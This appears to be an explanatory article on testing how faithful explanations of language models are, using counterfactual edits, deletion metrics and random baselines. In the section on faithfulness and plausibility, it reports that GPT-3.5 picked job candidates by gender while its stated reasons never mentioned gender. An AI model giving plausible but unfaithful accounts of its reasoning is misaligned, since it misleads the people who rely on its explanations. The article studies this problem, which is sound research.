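# Testing explanations of language models with counterfactual inputs: from text classifiers to open-ended generation

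## How a counterfactual test of an explanation works

A counterfactual test checks an explanation of a machine-learning model's output. The tester changes the input, runs the model again and compares the new output with what the explanation implies. For example, if an explanation attributes a positive verdict on a film review to the word "superb", replacing it with a weaker word should make the verdict less positive. The changed text is called a counterfactual input, and the model that produced the verdict is called the explained model.

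Researchers use such tests mainly on neural networks, which turn text into numbers and process them with too many layers of arithmetic for anyone to follow by eye. Most published tests involve models that choose among a few labels, because a change of label is easy to detect. The same test is much harder to carry out on free-text replies, which can differ in many more ways.

### The explained model and its outputs

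Given a text, a classifier assigns a probability to each label in a fixed set, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, and predicts the label with the highest probability. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, write this prediction as ŷ = argmax p(y | x), where x is the input and y ranges over the labels. The probabilities are useful to a tester because they show changes too small to alter the label. With two labels, a fall in P(positive) from 0.90 to 0.60 leaves the prediction "positive", while a fall to 0.35 changes it to "negative". A change in the predicted label is called a flip.

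A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains tens of thousands of tokens (Yin and Neubig, *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, 2022). The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the input and the tokens already written. Most systems sample each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same input can yield a different reply on every run.

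When researchers cannot read the probabilities directly, they estimate them by running the same prompt many times. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times and counted how often it gave each answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, drew 30 replies per prompt and counted how many showed a particular behaviour.

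A language model can also work as a classifier if the tester compares the model's scores for the tokens that name the labels. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used Google's small Gemma-2b model this way to classify film reviews and news stories. They used the label with the second-highest score as the foil, which is the alternative output that an explanation contrasts with the actual one.

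### Attributions, named concepts and free-text reasons

An attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output, and software often displays the scores as a heat map over the text. The common methods compute the scores in different ways:

- The gradient method differentiates the model's output score with respect to the numbers that represent each word, and takes the size of the result. A large value means that a slight change in those numbers would move the output a lot. Li, Chen and colleagues applied it to sentiment models in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015).
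- Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the word's own numbers and adds up the products, which gives each word a positive or negative score.
- Erasure runs the model with and without a word and takes the difference. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label.
- Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at those two points.
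- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on copies close to the original. The weights of the linear model are the scores.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes the change in the model's expected output when a word joins a subset of the other words, and computes a weighted average of that change over all subsets.

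These methods can disagree even about a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to the first input, while the Shapley calculation from game theory, on which SHAP is based, attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. A plain gradient has a more obvious defect. If a function rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat, the gradient in the flat part is zero, so the input gets no credit for the rise it caused.

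Language models add a difficulty because a single predicted token reflects grammar, meaning and context at once. Yin and Neubig gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it predicted "barking". Ordinary attributions usually put most weight on the last word before the prediction, which explains little beyond the "-ing". Yin and Neubig therefore score each input word for the actual token and subtract its score for an alternative token, the foil. The results show that "dog" favours "barking" over the foil "crying", while "stop" favours it over "walking".

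Some explanations refer to named concepts, which are qualities of a text that may be spread over several words. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, study restaurant reviews with four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Here an explanation estimates how much the classifier's scores would change if the reviewer had, say, disliked the food but felt the same about everything else. In one of their illustrations, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes a review with terrible lobster but the same decor and waiter.

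Free-text reasons are sentences that the explained model usually writes itself, before or after its answer. They can imply a good deal about how the model would answer other inputs. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) describe a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and adds that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. Matton and colleagues observe that when reasons mention only some parts of a question, they also imply that the other parts had no influence.

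### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. The judge may then rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

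Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time, and its stated reasons cited skills, character and age but never gender. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time, and its reasons still never cited gender. Each reason seems plausible when read alone, so the omission became visible only after the swap.

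Human readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Evidence that people work better with explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

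### The four steps

A heat map amounts to a claim about which words matter, and a tester can check the consequences of that claim. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives P(positive) = 0.90 for the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", and an attribution method ranks "superb" as the most important word. The test then runs as follows.

1. Derive a prediction from the explanation. If "superb" contributes most to the positive verdict, a weaker word in its place should lower P(positive) substantially.
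2. Make the edited input. The tester replaces "superb" with "passable" and leaves the rest alone: "The plot is thin but the acting is passable".
3. Run the explained model on the edited input. P(positive) comes out at 0.35.
4. Score the match between prediction and result. The probability has fallen by 0.55 and the label has flipped to "negative", as the attribution led the tester to expect.

The attribution could have failed this test in more than one way. If P(positive) had stayed at 0.88 after the edit, the classifier would have been relying on something other than the strength of "superb". A large effect from a low-ranked word would also have counted against the attribution. For example, if the attribution ranked "plot" near the bottom, but replacing "plot" with "story" lowered the probability to 0.30, that edit would have changed the output more than the edit to the top-ranked word.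 The fall of 0.55 is therefore much more informative when compared with the effects of editing low-ranked words. If every small edit to this sentence halved the probability, the result for "superb" would be little evidence for the ranking.

The test concerns what the classifier does, not whether 0.35 is a sensible rating for the edited review. A person might still rate a review of a film with passable acting as mildly positive, but even if the classifier's output is mistaken, an explanation of it can be completely faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human-provided correct labels to judge faithfulness, and Ge and colleagues compare only the classifier's outputs before and after the edit.

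A counterfactual test can show that a plausible attribution is misleading. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) studied a question-answering model that had correctly answered "yes" to a question whose answer depended on two films both being documentaries. Integrated gradients and a second attribution method gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary" in the accompanying text, so a user would probably think the model had compared them. Ye and colleagues replaced one occurrence with "romance", then the other, then both, and the model answered "yes" every time. Another attribution, which scored pairs of words and gave the "documentary" pairs little weight, looked less plausible but was a better guide to the model's behaviour.

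Scores can also fail in the opposite way, by giving little weight to text that determines the output. Li and colleagues reported an example in 2015. They gave a simple recurrent network, an early type of language-processing network, the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The gradient scores favoured the second clause and gave the first no credit. Yet the network correctly classed the sentence as very negative, and when Li and colleagues ran "though the plot is interesting" alone, it confidently returned "positive", which showed that the first clause had made the sentence negative.

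Each step involves a choice that can change the test's result. In step 1, the tester has to choose a rule for turning a set of scores into a definite forecast, because a heat map does not include one. Ye and colleagues want attributions to support specific statements, such as that the model compared two words, rather than the vague statement that a word was important. Their procedure adds up the attribution on the words that the edit will change, and forecasts that the answer will change if the total exceeds a threshold.

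The edit in step 2 should stay close to the original, since most attributions apply only to that input. Ribeiro and colleagues ask that explanations have "local fidelity", meaning that they match the model's behaviour near the input. They note that a feature that matters a great deal overall may hardly matter in a particular case. The edit should also read as normal text. Deleting "superb" would make the sentence ungrammatical, and the classifier might react to that.

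An erasure method scores a word by running the model without it, so a test that deletes the same single word would only repeat the measurement. Replacing the word, for example "superb" with "passable", tests the explanation on an input that was not used to compute the score.

For step 4, the tester can count how often the edits flip the label, or average how much the probability of the original label falls; Ge and colleagues do both. If the explanation predicts how much the classifier's scores will change, the tester can measure the distance between the predicted and actual changes, as Abraham and colleagues do with the restaurant reviews. Free-text explanations rarely give amounts, so researchers often ask a person or a second model to predict the answer to the changed question, with and without the explanation, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does.

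Counterfactual inputs can also serve as explanations themselves. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, describe these as minimally altered texts that change a classifier's output. For example, the "passable" version could explain why the review was classified as positive, by showing that changing this one word would have made the output negative. Someone building such an explanation searches for any small edit that changes the output and discards the edits that don't. In a test, an existing explanation determines what to edit, and an edit that doesn't change the output is evidence against that explanation. The techniques overlap in the work of Ge and colleagues, who search for an edit that changes the output but allow changes only to the words the attribution has picked out, and who take their measures from work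 on counterfactual explanations.

### Why a test of behaviour stands in for the true cause

The most direct way to check an explanation is to compare it with the real cause of the output, which is possible for very simple models. Ge and colleagues checked their own test against logistic regression, a classifier that adds up one weight per feature, so each feature's contribution can be read from the weights. A neural network has no single weight for each feature. Karvonen and colleagues write that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so explanations usually can't be checked against them directly. A tester can still change the input and observe how the output responds.

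Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that this was enough. When a result looked wrong, they could think of no empirical test that would show whether the altered input was odd, the model was misbehaving, or the attribution method was at fault. They derived their method, integrated gradients, from axioms instead. One axiom is that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero score. But axioms only rule out some methods. The Shapley calculation meets most of the same requirements as integrated gradients and still divides the credit differently in the two-input example, so you have to run a particular model to find out which scores better predict its behaviour.

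One clear failure on a well-made edit is enough to show that an explanation misdescribes the model somewhere, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that proving an explanation faithful would take a very large number of cases, perhaps every possible input. They expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They therefore recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, instead of looking for one that is always faithful.

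A successful forecast also has limits as evidence. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments on the input can test, and they exclude claims about the model's internal computation or the training data that produced the behaviour. In the film review, the fall from 0.90 to 0.35 supports the claim that the verdict depended on "superb", but it doesn't show whether the classifier combined "superb" with "acting" or simply reacted to a strong word of praise. To separate those two accounts, the tester would need another edit for which they imply different results, such as moving "superb" to a part of the sentence that has nothing to do with the film.

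## Deleting the important words

Someone who replaces "superb" with "passable" has to choose the new word, and a test on thousands of texts needs thousands of such choices. Deleting a word avoids this choice, so most automatic tests of attributions are deletion tests, which remove or mask the words that the attribution ranks highest and measure how much the output changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

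DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets, from film reviews to reports of clinical trials, and defined the two standard scores for deletion tests. Both scores apply to a rationale, which is the set of words that an explanation picks out as the basis for a prediction. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted label given the full text x. Let p(x \ r) be the probability of the same label after the tester removes the rationale r, and p(r) its probability when the model receives only the rationale. Then:

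- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x \ r)
- sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it. It also has a sufficiency close to zero or below, because the model stays confident when given the rationale alone. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, since a lower score means a more sufficient rationale.

For the earlier review, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", P(positive) is 0.90. If the rationale is "acting" and "superb", and the remaining text, "The plot is thin but the is", gives 0.25, comprehensiveness is 0.65. If "acting superb" gives 0.86, sufficiency is 0.04. A rationale of "plot" and "thin" would do badly on both measures. Removing those words might raise the probability to 0.96, for a comprehensiveness of −0.06, and keeping only those words might lower it to 0.10, for a sufficiency of 0.80.

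To turn an attribution into a rationale, the tester also needs a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues took the top k words, where k was the average length of the rationales that human annotators marked in the dataset. To depend less on one cut-off, they also removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results.

They ran the same calculation with random scores, because the raw numbers mean little without that comparison. On film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.058 for random scores. Attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each word, reached 0.129. On a dataset of factual claims to check against source texts, attention scored 0.037 and random scores 0.034, so attention was hardly better than chance at finding words whose removal mattered in that dataset.

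Comparing scores between models is less reliable than comparing scores between attributions of one model. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that a model's internal mechanism determines the highest and lowest scores that any ranking of the words could reach. One model may therefore score higher than another only because its range is wider.

Some papers define "sufficiency" differently. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines it as the probability that other inputs to which the explanation applies get the same label. If the explanation for labeling a photograph "savannah" is that it contains a zebra, the tester checks how often the classifier gives other photographs with zebras the same label, without deleting anything.

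### Redundant clues

Deletion tests become hard to interpret when a text contains more than one clue to the same answer. Suppose a classifier gives P(positive) = 0.95 for "The acting is superb and the script is brilliant". Removing either "superb" or "brilliant" lowers the probability to 0.94, and removing both lowers it to 0.40. Here are three ways to score the two words, with the fall in probability that each implies if the scores simply add up:

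| Scores for "superb" and "brilliant" | Expected fall without "superb" (actual: 0.01) | Expected fall without both (actual: 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.275 and 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 and 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Erasure gives the scores of 0.01 because it removes one word at a time. The Shapley calculation gives 0.275, the average of what "superb" adds when "brilliant" is absent (0.94 − 0.40 = 0.54) and when "brilliant" is present (0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01). The lopsided scores would fit a model that uses "superb" when it is present and uses "brilliant" only when "superb" is missing. Such a model could give exactly the same four probabilities as one that uses both words equally, so no combination of these deletions would distinguish the two models.

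Deleting the two words separately produces falls that add up to 0.02, but deleting them together produces a fall of 0.55, so no pair of scores can predict all the results by addition. Which scores are right depends on what they are meant to measure. A score of 0.01 for each word is correct for the effect of deleting that word alone, while 0.275 each is a reasonable way to divide the credit for their joint effect.

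Deleting only "superb" can't show whether the model uses the word, because deleting an irrelevant word such as "the" would also lower the probability by about 0.01. Sufficiency can help distinguish the two words. If the model returns 0.93 for "superb" alone and about 0.50 for "the" alone, then "superb" does provide evidence for the prediction, and its low comprehensiveness suggests that another clue in the text makes up for its absence.

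### The out-of-distribution objection

A classifier trained on complete reviews has probably never processed anything like "The plot is thin but the is", so the drop in confidence may show only that it handles broken text badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made this objection for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Machine learning assumes that test data resemble the training data, and deleting parts of an input violates that assumption.

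When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new model trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the damaged images, so the original model failed largely because the input was unfamiliar.

This can make a bad attribution look good. Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features were informative, and tested a ranking that put those four last. Removing features in that order should not reduce accuracy until the 12 uninformative ones are gone. But when the model was not retrained, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the ranking had put important features first.

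Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. They say there is no doubt about why a particular trained model's confidence fell. The tester replaced some words, and this model responds to that replacement by becoming less confident, even if a different model would cope better with the damaged text.

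Their own objection is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, and deletion tests can violate that expectation. They imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words and never sees the special mask token in training. A deletion test replaces a word with the mask and compares the model's outputs for the two. The training data did not determine the output for the mask, so that output depends largely on the random starting weights and other training settings. The explanation and its score then partly reflect those weights and settings.

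Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that dramatically raises a model's scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. The method works because rationales and the text left after removing them look different from each other and from ordinary inputs.

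### Retraining the model, or training it on damaged text

Hooker and colleagues address this problem by removing pixels and retraining the model. They rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method, replace the top-ranked share with a constant, train a new model on the modified images and measure its accuracy. If the attribution method found the informative pixels, the new model should do worse than one trained on images with random pixels removed. By this test, plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than choosing pixels at random, while two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better.

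Retraining takes a lot of computation. The study needed five training runs on each of 540 altered datasets. A more basic problem is that the attributions being tested are for the original model, not the newly trained one, which may also learn to use clues that the original ignored.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and dealt with part of the redundancy problem. In their example, "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so a retrained model can still recognise the review as positive. They therefore recomputed the attribution after each round of masking. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" near the top, and the next round masks it too.

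They plotted accuracy against the share of tokens masked and measured the area between the curves for attribution-based and random masking, as a percentage of the area that would result if accuracy collapsed immediately. No attribution method was consistently best. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, and −13.9% with an older recurrent network. A good result for an attribution method on one architecture is therefore poor evidence that it will do well on another.

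Masking can also introduce a clue to the label. Suppose the attribution marks "bad" as evidence for a negative label, and the tester masks it in the negative reviews. The word then remains only in positive reviews, so the retrained model can learn that "bad" means positive. Accuracy rises, and the attribution looks less faithful than it is. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the procedure has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions.

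Hase and colleagues avoid repeated retraining by including damaged texts in the model's original training. They add a second copy of each text, with the same label but most of its words removed at random. This lowered average accuracy over six datasets by 0.7 points but raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points.

The deletion scores also changed, often for the worse. One method Hase and colleagues tested draws random sets of words, computes the test score for each and keeps the best set. On a dataset of yes/no questions, the comprehensiveness of the sets it found fell from 55.78 to 31.62 points when the model had trained on damaged text. They conclude that scores are easier to raise when the inputs are unfamiliar, because some fragment will push the model's confidence to an extreme.

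This random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so a high score may show only that someone searched for one. Hase and colleagues accept choosing explanations this way once the model has trained on damaged text, but a score used to choose an explanation cannot also serve as an independent check on it.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. They left half of each training batch intact and masked between 0% and 100% of the tokens in the other half. They then ran a statistical test on the model's internal activity for signs that the masked texts were still unfamiliar, although passing the test can't prove that they were familiar. Attribution methods that mask words became consistently more faithful on these models.

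*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this requirement part of its definition of faithfulness. An attribution counts as faithful only for a stated family of edits that were included in the model's training, and only if it predicts their effects within a stated tolerance. Under this definition, a deletion test of an ordinary classifier provides no evidence about faithfulness. That seems too strict to me as a general rule for auditing, because people also need to check models that weren't trained for the test.

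### Comparing a rationale with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model as it is and compare each rationale with random sets of words. They keep the top-ranked 20% of tokens, alter the rest, and calculate how much of the original prediction survives:

retention = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

Here s is the model's score for its prediction, and s(empty) is the score with no text. In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.78 and an empty input scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of words of the same size. If the rationale beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

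They do this by altering the other words in two ways, called operators. One deletes them. The other replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding tokens on a list of words that would give away the label. In the example, replacement produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61. Retention falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%, although the rationale is the same.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. The largest gap they report between the operators, 44 percentage points, comes from a single case, Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement, while gradients stayed at about 83% under both. A tester who used only deletion would have slightly preferred attention to gradients, even though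 attention did worse than random under replacement.

Most of the other gaps are small. Of the 28 combinations of model and dataset for attention, half show a difference of less than three points, and only four show more than ten. Sampling error could explain many of the small differences, since the 95% interval around the 86.4% figure runs from 82.1% to 90.7%. In five of the 28 combinations, changing the operator moved the result across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

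Whether deletion or replacement gives the higher win rate also varies. On long film reviews, replacement often did better. For Llama 3.2, its win rate was 91.8%, against 71.3% for deletion. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four-fifths of a long review damages it severely, while replacement at least preserves its length.

Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50% against the random sets, and 14 of these used gradients. Some of the rates were close enough to 50% to be chance, but others were clearly worse. In one film review, the gradient method ranked "a" above "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", and the words it chose lost to every random set.

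Raw scores can hide such failures. In a separate study of models' written reasoning steps, Basu and Chakraborty compared ERASER's comprehensiveness with their own test, which uses random choices as a baseline. The two disagreed in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of those, comprehensiveness was favourable and their test was not, because removing almost anything damaged the output.

Replacing tokens reduces the out-of-distribution problem but does not remove it, since text like "Gorgeous a seductive an" is not normal English. The borrowed tokens can also carry information about the label, and the list of excluded words did not cover the topic words in the news dataset.

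### Keeping the amount of text equal

Another way to reduce the damage is to remove words at random, using their attribution scores as probabilities. A word with a score of 0.8 then has an 80% chance of staying in a sufficiency test and a 20% chance of staying in a comprehensiveness test. The tester removes a word by setting the numbers that represent it to zero. These soft-deletion scores use the full range of attribution scores and need no cut-off.

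Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this procedure. An attribution with higher scores overall keeps more words, and a model given more of the text tends to produce an output closer to the original. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores got a better soft sufficiency than integrated gradients, an established method, because they kept more of the review. Random scores kept about 80 words on average and got 0.132, while integrated gradients kept about 18 and got 0.089 (higher is better).

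Huang and Chan's correction raises every score in an attribution to the same power, chosen so that the average score equals a target. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 of three words on average. Raised to the power 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words. The ranking of the words stays the same. They adjust all the methods to the same target, repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95%, and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

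After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models and all five datasets, two of which involve generated text. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores got the best result on short film-review sentences with one of the two models. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 50%, and Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need that much context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

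Huang and Chan's own attribution method had the best average comprehensiveness. However, they tuned the number of network layers it uses on these same scores, separately for each dataset and model. This gives it an advantage over the other methods. Their correction also does not resolve the out-of-distribution objection, because a text with some of its words set to zero is still unlike normal input.

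### Checks for a deletion test

A tester should begin by comparing the rationale with a baseline of many random sets of words, each the same size as the rationale. Basu and Chakraborty calculate a p-value by adding one to the number of random sets that do at least as well as the rationale, then dividing by the total number of random sets plus one. A rationale that beats 46 of 50 random sets has a p-value of 5/51, or about 0.10. That is only modest evidence from one text, so the test needs many texts. The baseline is also easy to beat when most of the random words are ones like "the" and "is". Random sets of nouns, verbs and adjectives would be harder to beat.

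Testers should use at least two operators and report the result for each. For the Qwen 2.5 model on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 77.3% under deletion and 77.5% under replacement, which is much better evidence than either figure alone. If the operators disagree, the verdict depends on how the words were altered, and averaging the two figures would hide that. With language models, testers should also try at least two wordings of the prompt and report the result for each. On short film reviews, Basu and Chakraborty found that attention's win rate for GPT-2 fell from 72.7% to 43.4% when they switched to a shorter prompt.

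A tester comparing attributions should delete the same amount of text for each one, measured by the number of words deleted or, for soft deletion, the expected number. Testing several amounts is also useful because the score can change greatly with the amount. In the review with "superb" and "brilliant", removing one word gives a comprehensiveness of 0.01, and removing two gives 0.55.

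## Rewriting the important words into natural text

Deleting words leaves the model being explained with broken sentences, even when a tester deletes the same amount of text for every attribution. A tester can instead replace the important words so that the text reads naturally. Researchers have written the replacements by hand, searched for them with an algorithm, and generated them with a second language model.

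### Forecasting answers to hand-written edits

Ye and colleagues tested reading-comprehension models, which answer questions about a passage. They first state a hypothesis about what the model does, such as that it compares the genres of the two documentary films described earlier. If so, its answer should change from "yes" to "no" when "romance" replaces "documentary" in either place or in both. They record z = 1 if at least one edit changes the answer and z = 0 if none does. The model kept answering "yes", so z = 0, and the hypothesis is false for this passage.

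The test is whether someone who saw only the attribution for the original passage would have reached the same conclusion. Suppose, using invented scores, that integrated gradients gives the two occurrences of "documentary" a total of 0.60, and that any total above 0.35 counts as a forecast that the answer will change. The forecast is then z = 1, which is wrong because the answer did not change. Suppose also that an attribution method that scores pairs of words gives the pairs involving "documentary" a total of 0.10. That is below its threshold of 0.25, so it correctly forecasts z = 0.

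Ye and colleagues repeated this with 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts. They also used 50 "bridge" questions, which identify a person or thing indirectly. One asks what government position a certain woman held, and a model might look for any government position, regardless of who held it. When they added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model answered with that post. They based the forecast for these questions on how much of the attribution falls on the main part of the question, because a model that ignores the rest is easy to mislead. They also tested 276 questions from an existing collection of passages with misleading sentences added.

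The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts:

| Basis of the forecast | Yes/no questions | Bridge questions | Misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Attention attribution | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
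| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

The last two methods score pairs of words by applying the integrated-gradients calculation to a network's attention weights. The older version scales the weights in all layers at once. Ye and colleagues thought this could distort the result, because the weights in later layers depend on those in earlier ones. Their version changes one layer at a time.

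Their method is clearly ahead only on the yes/no questions, where it leads by 12 points, or six questions out of 50. On the bridge questions it leads SHAP by one question. Ye and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method its best accuracy on these same questions, so the figures probably overstate how well the attributions would predict new cases. A comparison that needs no threshold still favours their method on the yes/no questions. If you pick one question whose answer changed and one whose answer didn't, the first has the higher total 87.9% of the time with their method and 75.2% of the time with integrated gradients.

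Some changes in behaviour could not be predicted from any of the attributions. For example, reordering the paragraphs of a passage often changed the model's answer, but scores for words or pairs of words don't show the effect of paragraph order.

### Searching for an edit that flips the label

Ge and colleagues argue that hand-written edits restrict a test to small datasets, so they search for edits automatically. They also object to testing explanations by deleting words. Suppose two texts are identical except for the last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other, and a classifier labels them positive and negative. If an explanation picks out the last word in each case, deleting it leaves the same text twice. The classifier must give that text one label, so the deletion changes only one of the two predictions. One explanation therefore passes the test and the other fails, although both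 identify the deciding word.

Their discrete search is for features with a limited number of possible values, such as the entries in a census record. It goes through every combination of values for the features in the explanation until the label flips. For example, if a classifier predicts that someone is a student and the explanation is the age group "10–16", the search tries the other age groups and may find that "35–48" changes the predicted occupation. If no combination works, the explanation gets no credit for that record.

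Trying every word in a vocabulary at several positions would take too long, so for text they use a continuous search. A classifier represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the search adjusts the vectors of the selected words to minimise

Σ‖w − w′‖² + α · p(ŷ | x′)

Here w is a selected word's original vector, w′ is the adjusted one, x′ is the edited input and ŷ is the original label. The first term keeps the edit small, the second lowers the probability of the original label, and α sets the balance between them. The final score is the share of inputs whose label flips, divided by the average distance between original and edited inputs. An attribution scores well if small changes to the vectors of its chosen words flip many labels.

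The formula doesn't require an adjusted vector to match a real word, so the edited input may not correspond to any text. The search can also flip most labels whichever words are selected. On film reviews, it flipped 87.4% of predictions when the words were chosen at random and 92.0% when they came from Anchor, a method that looks for rules sufficient to determine the prediction. The scores differ mainly because the random words' vectors had to move further, by an average of 0.157 compared with 0.109 for Anchor's.

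To validate the score, Ge and colleagues used the logistic regression models mentioned earlier, whose weights show which features matter. They ranked six explanation methods by the share of important features each one recovered, then counted how many of the 15 pairs of methods each test put in the same order. On census records, their discrete search ordered all 15 pairs correctly, while comprehensiveness ordered 13. On film reviews, the continuous search ordered 14 correctly and comprehensiveness again ordered 13.

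That is an advantage of two pairs on one dataset and one pair on the other, and one of the six "methods" was the regression's own weights. In a neural network, unlike in logistic regression, one word's effect can depend on another word, so this validation can't show whether the score would still rank explanations of a neural network correctly.

### Using a language model as the editor

A language model can propose replacements that are real words and fit the sentence. A model that rewrites an input this way is called an editor. BERT, a language model from 2018, suits this task because it was trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides.

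Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that such a model, if allowed to fill the gap freely, can put the original word back. When "stepping" is hidden in the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gives it a probability of 0.98, so nearly every replacement is the original word and the classifier's output hardly changes. An attribution method that scores words by replacing them with BERT's guesses therefore gave "stepping" a score near zero, and the score stayed there even after Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights.

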